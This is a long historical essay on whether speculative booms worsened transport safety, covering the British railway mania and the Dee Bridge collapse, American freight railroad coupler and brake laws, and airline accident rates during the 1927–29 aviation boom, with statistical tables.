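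At the inquest, Stephenson argued that part of the train had left the rails and struck the girder, and several eminent engineers supported him. The jury decided that the girder had been too weak for fast trains. It still called the deaths accidental, and asked the government to find out whether other bridges of this kind were safe. Two years later, a royal commission reported that cast iron strong enough for a stationary load tended to fail after fewer than 900 repetitions of a moving load.

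Ignorance explains more of the bridge's failure than haste does. Few engineers understood metal fatigue, the bridge had carried much heavier trains without trouble, and a government inspector had passed it. Velez describes an engineer who misjudged what to test, not one who skipped tests to meet a deadline. Yet some of the ignorance was avoidable. In 1846 the foundry could have loaded one side of a girder at little cost, and might have discovered the weakness. The boom probably contributed by encouraging engineers to enlarge designs that had worked before and put them straight into service, so that they were tested with passengers aboard. Stephenson afterwards gave up the design and turned to other types of iron bridge.

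Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the other great railway engineer of the day, thought the commission was dangerous. In a letter to its members, he warned that rules for iron bridges would hold back progress by "recording and registering as law the prejudices or errors of today". He thought leading engineers would be too busy to fight the rules, and bad engineers could follow them to the letter and still make terrible mistakes. He also argued that even if cast iron was untrustworthy then, someone might find a better way of making it at any time. A year or so later he wrote that he never used cast iron if he could help it, so he wasn't defending Stephenson's choice of material.

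Brunel had a point about premature rules. The Board of Trade later set a limit on the stress in iron bridges, and in 1864 the engineer William Fairbairn complained that it rested on limited data and didn't distinguish stretching from squeezing. But Brunel wanted to rely instead on competition between engineers and on public opinion, and neither had stopped a celebrated engineer from building a bridge at the Dee that was too weak. His argument also works much better against fixed designs than against compulsory tests, because requiring each girder to be loaded as trains would load it wouldn't have prevented anyone from inventing better iron.

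### After the money ran short

By 1849 ordinary railway shares paid an average dividend of under 2%, and companies with unfinished lines badly wanted income from them. The Commissioners of Railways, who had taken over the Board of Trade's railway work in 1846, postponed 11 openings as unsafe in 1848 and 42 in 1849, although companies opened fewer miles in 1849. The Spectator's *The Report of her Majesty's Commissioners of Railways, for 1849* attributed the increase to companies' eagerness to add mileage. The inspectors may also have become stricter after the Dee bridge disaster.

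Accidents beyond passengers' control nevertheless fell by a third that year, while passenger numbers grew by 10%. But casualties more than doubled in 1850, and in 1851 injuries rose by another 104% while traffic grew by 17%. Simmons pointed out that railways had also been running with fewer workers per mile of open line, down from 10.27 in 1849 to 9.49 in 1851.

He gave reasons for caution about this. New lines ran through quieter districts and needed fewer people, and management might have improved. Dividing passengers by workers gets around the first of these objections, because a quiet line has fewer of both:

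| Year | Workers per mile | Passengers per worker | Injured per million passengers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1849 | 10.3 | 1,140 | under 1.5 |
| 1850 | 9.6 | 1,210 | 2.4 |
| 1851 | 9.5 | 1,340 | 4.2 |
| 1856 | 12.0 | 1,270 | 2.2 |
| 1857 | 12.3 | 1,270 | 4.5 |

Each worker handled 18% more passengers in 1851 than in 1849, so quieter lines can't be the whole explanation. But thinner staffing doesn't predict injuries very well. Workers per mile fell most between 1848 and 1849, when accidents were declining. In 1857, staffing was back to its 1848 level, yet injuries per passenger were higher than in 1851.

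Simmons also suspected excursion trains, which had spread mainly in the previous two years. These were extra trains, often crowded, added to lines that already ran scheduled services. A collision involving one could injure many people, so injuries might rise even if collisions didn't. The Great Exhibition, which brought huge numbers of travelers to London in 1851, can't explain the rise by itself, because casualties had already doubled in 1850 and the injury rate was just as high in 1852. Excursions may also have been partly a result of the bust, since railways with too much track and too little revenue had a strong incentive to fill trains at low fares.

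A collision at Bolton in August 1852 involved both extra trains and dependence on one man. The pointsman's employers had warned him to stay late because extra trains were coming. He left about a quarter of an hour after his usual time, leaving the signal lamp he looked after unlit, and a train ran into a line of five others in the dark. Fifteen passengers were hurt, and the pointsman hanged himself that night.

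The government was economizing too. In 1848 it left the top post at the Railway Commission vacant to save money, a minister told the House of Lords, which cut the Commission's expected annual cost from about £13,500 to £10,700. A Commons motion to repeal the Act that created the Commission failed by 73 votes to 62. Hansard lists "Hudson, G." and "Stephenson, R." among the supporters. These were George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, and the designer of the Dee Bridge. Not all the supporters wanted less inspection. The motion's sponsor said he would be happy to see qualified engineers do the work more cheaply at the Board of Trade. Ministers reported further "considerable reductions" in February 1849, and in 1851 the Board of Trade took the work back. It is hard to connect any of this with the injuries, because the saving that ministers described in detail was the chief's salary,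 and in 1849 the remaining inspectors were active enough to postpone 42 openings.

Shortage of money is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the injuries of 1850 and 1851. We would learn more by comparing rich and poor railways in the same year. Safety records varied widely between companies, and by 1856 some lines had gone six years without an accident.

### "Negligence or false economy"

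Galton also wrote the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856. Of the 71 accidents that inspectors investigated that year, only three were due entirely to circumstances nobody could have guarded against, and only six entirely to careless workers. He concluded that in most cases managers could have removed the danger but had not, because of "negligence or false economy". One company, short of competent drivers, had put a man who couldn't read its rulebook in charge of an express, at a pound a week. Another kept a boy of 16 on duty for 15 hours a day.

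The most common way to keep trains apart was also one of the worst. Stations held each train until some minutes after the previous one had left, which was safe only if both then ran at the same speed. On the Chester and Holyhead line, a goods train set out to run 14 miles at 20 miles an hour, and a mail train followed 17 minutes later at 40. By then the goods train was less than six miles ahead. At those speeds, the mail train would catch up in another 17 minutes, just over 11 miles from the start. Both trains kept to their planned speeds, and they collided at about that point.

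The remedy was the block system, which separates trains by distance instead of time. A railway divides its line into sections, and a signalman lets a train into a section only after the next signalman has telegraphed that the previous train has left it. Some lines used this system in 1856, and Galton found collisions much rarer on them. Those lines still had three collisions that year. In two of them, a train entered an occupied section after a mistake by railway staff and had too little braking power to stop in time.

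Better brakes were therefore the other half of the solution. A typical train had a few hand brakes, and the driver had to rely on guards to apply most of them. Continuous brakes let one person brake the whole train at once. The Board of Trade had been urging companies to fit more brakes since 1844. Galton reckoned that drivers would have avoided a very large majority of collisions if they could have stopped within three or four hundred yards.

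Yet Galton opposed making any of this compulsory, for reasons close to Brunel's. He argued that railways were still improving and that a legal standard would hold them at their current level. It would also let managers blame the government when something went wrong. Companies already had to pay compensation for accidents, so he thought shareholders had the same interest in safety as the public. He believed managers had still left many obvious dangers in place because shareholders didn't know about them until somebody was hurt, and managers were unlikely to expose their own mistakes. He wanted an independent official to investigate every important accident in public. A parliamentary committee in 1858 agreed that the companies should keep responsibility for safety.

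Galton got roughly what he wanted in 1871, when an Act of Parliament gave inspectors legal power to investigate accidents and summon witnesses. Later in the decade, companies had to publish how much of their track had the block system and how many of their carriages had continuous brakes. This publicity did some good, and most of England's main lines had adopted the block system by the late 1880s, but many Irish lines hadn't.

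On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones on. This disabled the train's continuous brakes, which worked only while the carriages were connected. The rear carriages rolled back down and struck the next train, which the railway had sent up after a time interval. About 80 people died, many of them children. Within three months Parliament empowered the Board of Trade to require the block system and automatic continuous brakes, which come on if a train breaks in two. Hansard (1913) records that collisions involving passenger trains killed two passengers and injured 456 in 1912, compared with 12 and 970 in 1875, although the railways were carrying far more people by then.

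### Why it took four decades

Some of the delay over brakes was reasonable. Good automatic brakes didn't exist until the 1870s, so a law passed in 1856 might have forced companies to buy something worse. Companies also ran carriages over one another's lines, and a continuous brake is of little use unless every carriage in the train has a compatible one. By 1858 the companies together owned nearly 13,000 passenger carriages. When better brakes arrived, two American designs competed for the British market, and companies disagreed about which to buy. A government decision in the late 1870s could have settled the disagreement sooner.

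Companies had a much weaker case for delaying the block system. The telegraph was available, and a company could install the system on its own lines without consulting anybody. But the company had to pay for equipment and signalmen.

The Mania made safety improvements harder because it produced thousands of miles of railway before the industry had settled on safe methods, so most improvements had to be retrofits. The Commissioners of Railways' *BoT Report into Accident between Lostock Hall & Blackburn* (2023) covers an 1849 accident at a level crossing in Lancashire. The inspector was reluctant to demand a bridge there, partly because it would be very expensive and mean knocking down houses. The Mania also left the companies with poor returns on what they had built. Average dividends on ordinary shares were still only 3.6% in 1857.

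Poverty can't explain the whole delay, since many companies paid for the block system long before the law required it. Slower companies delayed because they were allowed to. Officials sincerely believed that compulsion would do harm, and the industry had many allies in Parliament. During the 1848 debate on the Commissioners, one member remarked that there were enough railway men on the opposite benches to form a company's committee.

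## Why did American railroads stay dangerous for so long?

In 1889 American railroads killed about one worker in 375, more than twice the British rate. Their builders had long distances to cover and little traffic to pay for the track, and the companies usually owed little or nothing when a worker died. Safer couplers and brakes existed by the 1880s, but companies constantly exchanged freight cars, so a company gained little from fitting the new equipment unless others did too.

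### America and Britain compared

The best early comparison of passenger deaths on American and British railroads covers only one American state, Massachusetts. In *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), Charles Francis Adams, a former railroad commissioner there, reported that accidents beyond passengers' control killed about one person per 13 million journeys in Massachusetts from 1872 to 1879, and one per 14.5 million in Great Britain from 1870 to 1877. Adams added 19% to the British journey count because the official returns left out season-ticket journeys.

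The two rates look almost equal, but a single accident could change the Massachusetts rate greatly. The state recorded 274 million journeys in those years, which implies about 21 deaths, and one wreck at Wollaston in 1878 killed 21 people. If Adams had started a year earlier, he would have included a collision at Revere that killed 29, and the rate would have roughly doubled. Massachusetts was also small and densely populated, and Adams said nobody had the figures to judge the whole country. A national rate per journey would also have made the country with longer trips look more dangerous.

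National figures for workers begin in the late 1880s. The economic historian Mark Aldrich gives these death rates in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (2001). Trainmen are brakemen and others who work on and around moving trains. The last row excludes coupling and braking deaths.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers per year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All British railroad workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
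| All American railroad workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British trainmen | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| American trainmen | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| – coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| – braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| – all other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |

These rates are not adjusted for how far each worker's trains ran. The American government had also only just begun collecting accident reports, so the early ones may have missed some deaths, which would make the true gap in 1889 even wider.

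### Cheap lines and cheap accidents

Aldrich's explanation starts with geography. American railroads ran long distances through thinly populated country and earned most of their money from freight, which was more dangerous for workers than passenger service. Because traffic was thin and wages were high, companies economized on both capital and labor. They built lightly and used few signals, which caused many derailments and collisions. In a review of Aldrich's later book, *Death Rode the Rails*, Williams-Searle lists some of the economies: strips of light iron for rails, cast-iron wheels, and single-track main lines shared by trains running in opposite directions.

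Traffic matters because safety equipment costs about the same however many trains use it. Suppose signals cost $500 a mile each year. On a line with 40 trains a day, they add about 3 cents to the cost of running a train one mile. On a line with four trains a day, they add 34 cents.

Accidents to workers also cost companies very little. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had known the risk, was partly at fault, or was hurt by a coworker's mistake. According to surveys from around 1900, only about half the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

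Federal aid gave some builders another reason to hurry. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, the government gave the companies building the first line to the Pacific land and loans of $16,000 to $48,000 a mile, depending on the terrain, as they finished each stretch. An 1864 act doubled the land grants and loans, according to *The Inside Track*, The American Scholar's review of a history by Richard White. If a company could lay 200 miles in a season with flimsy bridges but only 150 with good ones, the good bridges would cost it $800,000 in loans that year at $16,000 a mile, besides the extra timber and iron. A company building alone would get the money later, but the Union Pacific and Central Pacific were building toward each other, so whichever built more slowly might lose miles to the other.

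White also describes owners who risked other people's money and gave the construction work to firms they secretly owned, which charged double the real cost. An owner who profits from building a line this way has less reason to care how long it lasts. But federal land grants went to only a minority of American railroads, and companies without them built cheaply too.

Most of these choices would have made sense without a speculative boom. A cautious investor would also have wanted a cheap single track across empty country, and payment by the mile rewards speed whatever investors expect of share prices. Speculation probably added to the danger by spreading already thin traffic over more lines, leaving each with less income to spend on signals. According to a review of White's book from the Independent Institute, a research organization, investors were deceived about how much traffic to expect,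 and promoters built several parallel lines across the continent.

The accident figures don't show how much difference speculation made. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, reprints a trade paper's count of deaths per million train miles. The rate rose from 0.55 in 1885 to 1.02 in 1887, the record year for building new track, and fell to 0.68 in 1889. A building boom could explain that rise and fall, but not the return to a rate above 1 in 1890, when companies were laying far less track. The count was also very incomplete, with 790 deaths for 1891, when the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, recorded 7,029.

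### Between the cars

Railroads joined most freight cars with a link and pin. As one car rolled toward another, a brakeman stood between them, guided a loose iron link into the socket on the approaching car and dropped a pin through it. If he was slow, the cars could crush his fingers or hand. He also had to judge how much room he had, because the space between cars varied. In an 1879 survey of five railroads, cited by the railroad history site ORHF, the gap between the heavy blocks beside the coupler was 28 inches on one line and 12½ on another.

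Stopping a freight train was dangerous too, because brakemen had to walk along the roofs of moving cars and turn the brakes by hand. Low bridges knocked many of them off. Massachusetts made railroads hang guards across the track that sharply rapped men on the roof before they reached a bridge. Adams reports that the raps so annoyed the brakemen that they kept destroying the guards, until the state made this a crime.

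In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that worked like two hooked hands and closed when the cars met. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept link-and-pin couplers on its 13,697 freight cars. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* (2006) explains that passenger cars rarely left their own company's lines, while freight cars constantly moved from one railroad to another.

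A little arithmetic shows why this mattered. If automatic couplers are spread evenly over the national fleet, two cars meeting at random will couple automatically only if both have them. With 10% of cars equipped, that happens once in 100 couplings. Equipping the last 10% of cars, by contrast, removes 19% of all hand couplings. The first companies to convert would therefore pay the same price per car as the last and get much less for it. (Real freight cars weren't mixed so thoroughly, so a company that converted alone would have done somewhat better than this.)

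Air brakes had a similar problem. The engineer controls them through a pipe that runs the length of the train, so a car without the pipe cuts off the brakes on every car behind it. Usselman (1984) lists the exchange of cars among many companies and technical problems as obstacles to air brakes on freight trains. George Westinghouse adapted his passenger brake to long freight trains only in about 1887, so companies had a good excuse for waiting until then.

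Voluntary agreement on couplers achieved little. In 1887 the railroads' car superintendents recommended Janney's design as the standard, and the next year its owners waived part of the patent so that other firms could make compatible couplers. Even so, less than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers in 1888. Some states passed their own laws, but according to the federal commissioner Charles McChord in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913), these made matters worse. Different states ended up with different couplers, and cars crossed state lines every day.

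Railroad lobbyists said that a federal law would cost $25 million to $30 million and bankrupt the industry. An 1891 report reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive puts the railroads' net earnings for that year at $365 million. The lobbyists' figure was therefore about 7 or 8% of one year's earnings, although companies also had to pay interest on heavy debts out of those earnings. The industry as a whole could afford the safety equipment but had little financial reason to buy it. McChord counts 433 employees killed while coupling cars in 1893. Aldrich puts the cost of a worker's death to a railroad at perhaps $200, so those deaths would have cost about $87,000 in total. Interest at 5% on $25 million would be $1.25 million a year. This comparison leaves out injuries, deaths from braking and the time the new equipment saved.

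### The Safety Appliance Act

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, spent years campaigning for a national railroad safety law after seeing a brakeman's hand crushed. Congress passed one on 2 March 1893. From 1898, interstate railroads could use only cars that coupled on impact and that workers could uncouple without going between them. Every train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen. Railroads faced a $100 penalty for each violation.

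With a common deadline, no company had to go first. A company that had fitted enough power brakes could also refuse other companies' cars if their brakes didn't work with its own. A worker injured by unlawful equipment could sue even if he had known about the danger and stayed in his job.

The law came at a bad time for railroad finances. A financial panic spread that spring, and by the end of the year the Union Pacific and the Northern Pacific, both land-grant railroads, were bankrupt. By mid-1898 only 68% of cars had safety couplers. The Commission extended the deadline twice, first by two years and then by seven months, to 1 August 1900.

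These rates for trainmen in coupling accidents are worked out from the yearly numbers that McDonald reprints:

| Year to June | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1893 | 1.73 | 49 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 35 |
| 1897 | 0.91 | 29 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 20 |
| 1902 | 0.63 | 11 |
| 1904 | 1.06 | 14 |
| 1907 | 0.86 | 13 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11 |

The largest fall in deaths came in the first year, long before the deadline. Couplers can't explain much of it, because companies could not have converted enough cars in twelve months. Much of it was probably due to the slump, since crews had fewer trains to put together and railroads cut the number of trainmen by 11%, presumably keeping the more experienced ones. The fall in injuries from 40 per 1,000 trainmen in 1896 to 11 in 1901 is better evidence that the new couplers worked, because it came while companies were converting their cars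 and hiring again. A trade paper at the time suggested that improved reporting was hiding part of the gain.

Buying the equipment wasn't enough, either. On 5 August 1900, four days after the final deadline, the Southern Pacific ordered a brakeman named Johnson to couple an engine to one of its dining cars at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the two makes didn't work together. Johnson lost a hand when he went between the engine and the car to couple them manually. An appeals court ruled that the company had obeyed the law because each coupler worked automatically with others of the same make. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1904, in an opinion published by Justia, because Congress had meant to keep men from having to go between the cars. Maintenance was also poor. McChord reports that inspectors found defects in 312 of every 1,000 cars they examined in 1904, but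 in only 45 per 1,000 by 1911.

By 1901 American trainmen were dying in coupling accidents at almost the same rate as British trainmen (0.78 and 0.74 per 1,000). But the American death rate from all causes was more than three times the British rate, and had risen since 1895. The law had reduced the dangers it covered, while deaths from other causes had grown by about 60%.

### The rush before 1907

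Freight traffic grew greatly after the slump of the 1890s, and tracks and yards became crowded. By McChord's figures, the average train load doubled between 1893 and 1911, and the freight moved per trainman rose by about 80%.

According to the Commission's accident bulletins, reproduced in *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, railroads killed 2,793 employees in 1902 and 4,218 in 1907. Most of that increase came from hiring, since the number of workers grew by 41% while deaths per 1,000 workers rose only from 2.3 to 2.5. Passenger deaths more than doubled, from 271 to 571, and travel probably didn't grow nearly as fast. Counting everyone, including people walking on the tracks, railroads killed nearly 12,000 people in 1907, which made them the country's largest cause of violent death (Aldrich, *Death Rode the Rails*, 2010).

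Traffic fell after the panic of October 1907. In 1908 employee deaths dropped by 40% and passenger deaths by 41%, while the workforce shrank by only 14%. Deaths fell too quickly for a safety program to have been the cause. By 1910 business had recovered, and the workers' death rate had climbed from 1.8 back to 2.2 per 1,000. Aldrich finds the same pattern in later decades. Safety got worse in busy years, when companies worked their equipment to the limit and hired many new employees.

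The years before 1907 are better evidence about crowding than about speculation, because the extra trains carried real freight and the technology was already about 70 years old. Still, a speculative boom that fills the tracks and brings in new workers should have similar effects. The two slumps reduced deaths almost at once, though any harm from neglected track would have come later.

Congress responded to the deaths with a series of narrow laws. From 1908, one of them limited train crews to 16 hours of work at a stretch. The Commission began asking Congress in 1903 to require block signaling, as Britain had since 1889, but Congress had still not agreed ten years later. Railroads extended block signaling anyway, from about 48,700 miles of line in 1906 to 76,400 in 1911. McChord warned that signals protected only trains whose engineers noticed and obeyed them.

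Aldrich gives more credit to a 1908 law that made it much easier for injured railroad workers to sue. A death that had cost a company perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000. At that price, the coupling deaths of 1893 would have cost the railroads $866,000, enough to cover most of the yearly interest on the equipment. Large companies set up safety departments and began looking for hazards before anyone was hurt. The workers' death rate fell to 1.0 per 1,000 in 1923 and 0.5 in 1931.

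Williams-Searle thinks Aldrich gives too little credit to Coffin and to the railroad unions, which hired lobbyists and pressed for safety while trying to keep their employers solvent. He also reports Aldrich's conclusion that financially successful railroads were the real innovators in safety. If Aldrich is right, financial success helped railroads improve safety, but mostly after the law had made workers' deaths expensive.

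## Did the aviation boom of 1927 to 1929 cost lives?

American airlines had about one fatal accident for every million miles they flew in 1928 and 1929, while investors were pouring money into aviation. In 1930, after the stock market crash, they flew three and a half million miles per fatal accident. But Army and Navy flying, which had no shareholders, also became much safer around the same time, so the airlines' improvement may not mean that the boom had been killing people.

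### Lindbergh and the money

Congress regulated aviation before the boom began. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 let the Department of Commerce license pilots and aircraft, mark out airways and investigate accidents. Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris a year later, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Pioneering Years* dates Wall Street's rush into aviation from his flight. Airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929.

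Published totals for aviation investment differ because they measure different things. According to American Heritage's *Transcontinental Air Transport, Inc* (2025), investors put at least $550 million into aircraft and related companies between 1927 and 1929. Parks (2013), in *Flying high before the (stock market) crash*, gives $1 billion, but that is what aviation securities were worth on the New York Stock Exchange. A company that sells a tenth of its shares for $10 million has a market value of $100 million but has received only $10 million. The $550 million is a better guide to what companies could spend. It may still be too high, because some of the money went to the previous owners of companies that financiers bought. Even so, it was nearly eight times the value of all the aircraft and parts that American factories made in 1929, which the Aircraft Industries Association of America's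 *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1945* (1945) puts at $71 million.

The boom brought in many small manufacturers. Parks looked at 199 aircraft registered in one week of December 1928 and found that they came from 53 companies, 39 of which had only one aircraft on the list. Half of the new aircraft had engines left over from the First World War. Government inspectors had approved only about half of the 199 to carry people or goods for hire between states.

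Some investment also paid for precautions. Transcontinental Air Transport had the backing of General Motors and the Pennsylvania Railroad when it opened in July 1929. It flew passengers across the country by day, in three-engined Fords with radios, and put them on trains at night because the government hadn't finished lighting the route. The first train also carried them past the Alleghenies, which airmail pilots feared. The planes stopped about every 250 miles, partly for safety. Yet in early September one of them hit Mount Taylor, in New Mexico, during a thunderstorm, killing all eight people aboard. The airline could afford the best aircraft available, but there was not yet a reliable way to fly through a storm. That same month an Army pilot, James Doolittle, took off and landed using only his instruments, in an experiment funded by a private foundation.

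### Airline accidents from 1927 to 1940

These official figures for domestic scheduled airlines come from the Aircraft Industries Association. Deaths include crew and people on the ground. The last column, from TIME (1940), covers 1933 to 1939.

| Year | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Miles flown (millions) | Fatal accidents per million miles | Passenger-miles per passenger death (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
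| 1927 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 0.69 | – |
| 1928 | 11 | 23 | 10.4 | 1.06 | – |
| 1929 | 21 | 36 | 22.4 | 0.94 | – |
| 1930 | 9 | 33 | 32.0 | 0.28 | – |
| 1931 | 13 | 38 | 42.8 | 0.30 | – |
| 1932 | 16 | 36 | 45.6 | 0.35 | – |
| 1933 | 9 | 28 | 48.8 | 0.18 | 22 |
| 1934 | 8 | 29 | 41.0 | 0.20 | 11 |
| 1935 | 8 | 29 | 55.4 | 0.14 | 21 |
| 1936 | 8 | 61 | 63.8 | 0.13 | 10 |
| 1937 | 5 | 52 | 66.1 | 0.08 | 12 |
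| 1938 | 5 | 35 | 69.7 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 1939 | 2 | 12 | 82.6 | 0.02 | 81 |
| 1940 | 3 | 45 | 108.8 | 0.03 | – |

The accident rate was higher in 1928 than in 1927, but there were only four accidents in 1927, too few to show that flying had become more dangerous. The fall in 1930 is much harder to attribute to chance. If the risk per mile had been the same in 1929 and 1930, a difference this large would occur only about once in 750 times.

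The bust didn't reverse the improvement. Fatal accidents per mile rose slightly in 1931 and 1932, but chance could explain the increase. The rate of all airline accidents, which is more reliable because it is based on more accidents, improved through the worst of the Depression. Airlines flew 368,000 miles per accident in the first half of 1932, according to *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933). TIME (1935) reported just over 500,000 miles per accident for 1933 and nearly 700,000 for 1934.

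Passengers in the boom still ran a risk that few people would accept today. In 1929, 18 of the airlines' 173,405 passengers died, or about one in 9,600. Ten years later the rate was one in 190,000. A newspaper report, *Aeroplane Flying*, describes how a New York brokerage tried to reassure the public by comparing the 1929 rate of 10.4 deaths per 100,000 airline passengers with a rate of 20.9 for car accidents. But the car rate was almost certainly annual deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, while the airline rate was deaths per 100,000 journeys. Somebody who flew once a month would have had a yearly risk of about 125 in 100,000, six times the figure for cars.

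### Amateurs, soldiers and sailors

Most of the people who died in American civil aviation were not on airliners. Official figures for private flying also include charter trips and test flights. TIME worked out from the official report for late 1929 that a man who flew 10,000 miles a year could expect a fatal crash in his 106th year if he used the airlines, but in his 37th if he flew in other aircraft. The Aircraft Industries Association also gives military rates, with the Army's years ending in June:

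| Year | Private flying: deaths | Private flying: deaths per million miles | Army: fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Navy: deaths per 100,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1927 | 146 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 25.1 |
| 1928 | 362 | 6.0 | 13.7 | 25.5 |
| 1929 | 457 | 4.1 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
| 1930 | 507 | 4.6 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 1931 | 400 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 1932 | 321 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| 1933 | 310 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
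| 1934 | 325 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 1935 | 262 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 1936 | 272 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 1937 | 283 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1938 | 275 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| 1939 | 314 | 1.7 | 4.4 | – |
| 1940 | 330 | 1.2 | 4.7 | – |

Deaths in private flying tripled between 1927 and 1929, but private flyers covered nearly four times as many miles. For 1928 and 1929 together, the rate was 4.8 deaths per million miles, the same as in 1927. The rate for 1928 alone was higher, but all these rates rely on round mileage figures (30, 60 and 110 million miles for the three years) that must be estimates.

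Beginners don't seem to have pushed the death rate up either. The government issued 545 student pilot certificates in 1927, 9,717 in 1928 and 20,400 in 1929. Some of the early increase occurred because licensing was new. But if inexperience had been driving the death rate, it should have been higher in 1929 than in 1928, and it was lower.

The boom led to more deaths in that it put far more people in the air. Private flying killed 311 more people in 1929 than in 1927. Many of the dead were not pilots. *Aeroplane Accidents in U.S.A* (1931) counts 104 passengers among the dead in the second half of 1930.

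The military figures help explain why airline safety improved so much in 1930. Between 1927 and 1930 the Navy's death rate fell by 73% and the Army's rate of fatal accidents by 43%. Military pilots flew different missions, but they faced the same weather and benefited from many of the same advances in engines and instruments. The airlines also got more help from the ground in 1930, when government weather stations along the airways increased from 58 to 143 and radio-range stations, which guided pilots by radio signal, from 9 to 33. Better equipment therefore probably accounts for much of the airlines' progress, but perhaps not all of it, because their fatal accident rate fell by 70% in a single year, faster than the Army's or the Navy's. Some of the weaker airlines may have closed or merged once investors stopped supporting them.

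If the death rate in private flying had fallen by 43% by 1930, as the Army's accident rate did, about 300 people would have died that year instead of 507. Something other than the boom was probably keeping the rate high, because it stayed above four per million miles until 1934, long after the boom had ended.

### The crash that killed Knute Rockne

The Air Commerce Act required the Department of Commerce both to make the causes of accidents public and to encourage flying. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how these duties conflicted. The Department's Aeronautics Branch at first published detailed accident reports, but the industry protested, and the Branch switched to half-yearly statistics that didn't explain individual crashes. One night in January 1930, employees of Central Air Lines destroyed the wreckage of a fatal crash near Kansas City. A government inspector had given permission,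 explaining that officials were "trying to sell aviation to the public".

Officials had some good reasons for keeping crash findings secret. They had no power to summon witnesses, and they feared lawyers would use the findings in lawsuits. People also spoke more freely in private. Senator Hiram Bingham told colleagues about a crash that nobody could explain until a friend of the dead pilot confided that they had been drinking together. But the Department sometimes gave its findings to the airline while refusing them to the victims' families. Secrecy also protected careless airlines, since passengers couldn't avoid a company whose record they couldn't see. The Department adopted this policy soon after it began work in 1926, so the boom didn't create it, but the boom did give companies more to lose from bad news.

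On 31 March 1931 a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas. All eight people aboard died, including Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach and one of the most famous men in the country. The wing had a wooden frame with plywood glued over it. Moisture could weaken the glue inside, and inspectors couldn't check the joints without removing the plywood.

Reporters demanded an explanation, and within days the Department broke with its policy and gave one. It said that ice had broken a propeller and that the vibration had torn the wing off. Five days later it withdrew this explanation because investigators had found the propeller buried beneath the spot where they had dug out the engine. It then said that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments and that he had overstrained the wing while pulling out of a dive. Neither statement blamed the wing's construction,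 but that May the Department temporarily stopped Fokkers of this type from carrying passengers.

Like the Dee Bridge, the wooden wing had a weakness that ordinary inspection couldn't find when engineers put it into service. Speculation may have increased the number of these aircraft in service, but nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone skipped a test to save time. Congress ended the secrecy in 1934. It gave the Department power to summon witnesses and publish its findings, and barred lawyers from using those findings in court.

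### The airmail crisis and the Cutting crash

Airlines in these years depended on government payments for carrying mail. In 1930 the postmaster general, Walter Brown, steered the contracts to large companies that could afford multi-engined passenger aircraft. A Senate investigation suggested he had rigged the bidding, and in February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt canceled the contracts and ordered the Army to fly the mail. Several Army pilots soon died, and within months private companies were carrying the mail again.

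The Army had no rivals to beat and no shareholders to please, but its pilots had little practice at flying in darkness and bad weather. Its fatal accident rate for the year to June 1934 was 45% higher than the year before. (It had been nearly as high in 1932, so the airmail may not explain the whole increase.)

On 6 May 1935 a TWA airliner running short of fuel crashed in Missouri in poor visibility. Five people died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the Aeronautics Branch was now called, investigated the accident even though its own equipment might have helped to cause it, and put much of the blame on the airline. A Senate committee blamed the Bureau, citing its navigation aids among other failings.

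The government had cut back some of that equipment. Its airway beacons fell from 1,988 in 1932 to 1,520 in 1934, and weather stations from 234 in 1932 to 203 in 1935. These cuts to public spending may be the clearest sign that the bust weakened safety practice in aviation. But they weren't simply neglect, because the number of radio-range stations rose from 68 to 137 over the same three years, and radio works in fog that would hide a beacon.

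### Did competition endanger passengers?

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave a new authority power over airline safety, routes and fares. Supporters argued that unrestrained competition would endanger passengers, because airlines that undercut each other would lose money and then spend less on safety. Recent accidents seemed to support them. TIME reported that airlines flew far fewer passenger-miles per death in 1936 and 1937 than in 1933. In 1939, the first full year under the Act, nine passengers died in about 733 million passenger-miles, or one per 81 million.

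But 1933 had been a lucky year. Only eight passengers died in the nine fatal accidents that year, and 11 of the year's 28 deaths were of ground crew or bystanders. The average flight carried between three and four passengers, so nine crashes could easily have killed 30 passengers. In 1936 airlines flew 31% farther than in 1933 and had one fewer fatal accident, but many more people died in each.

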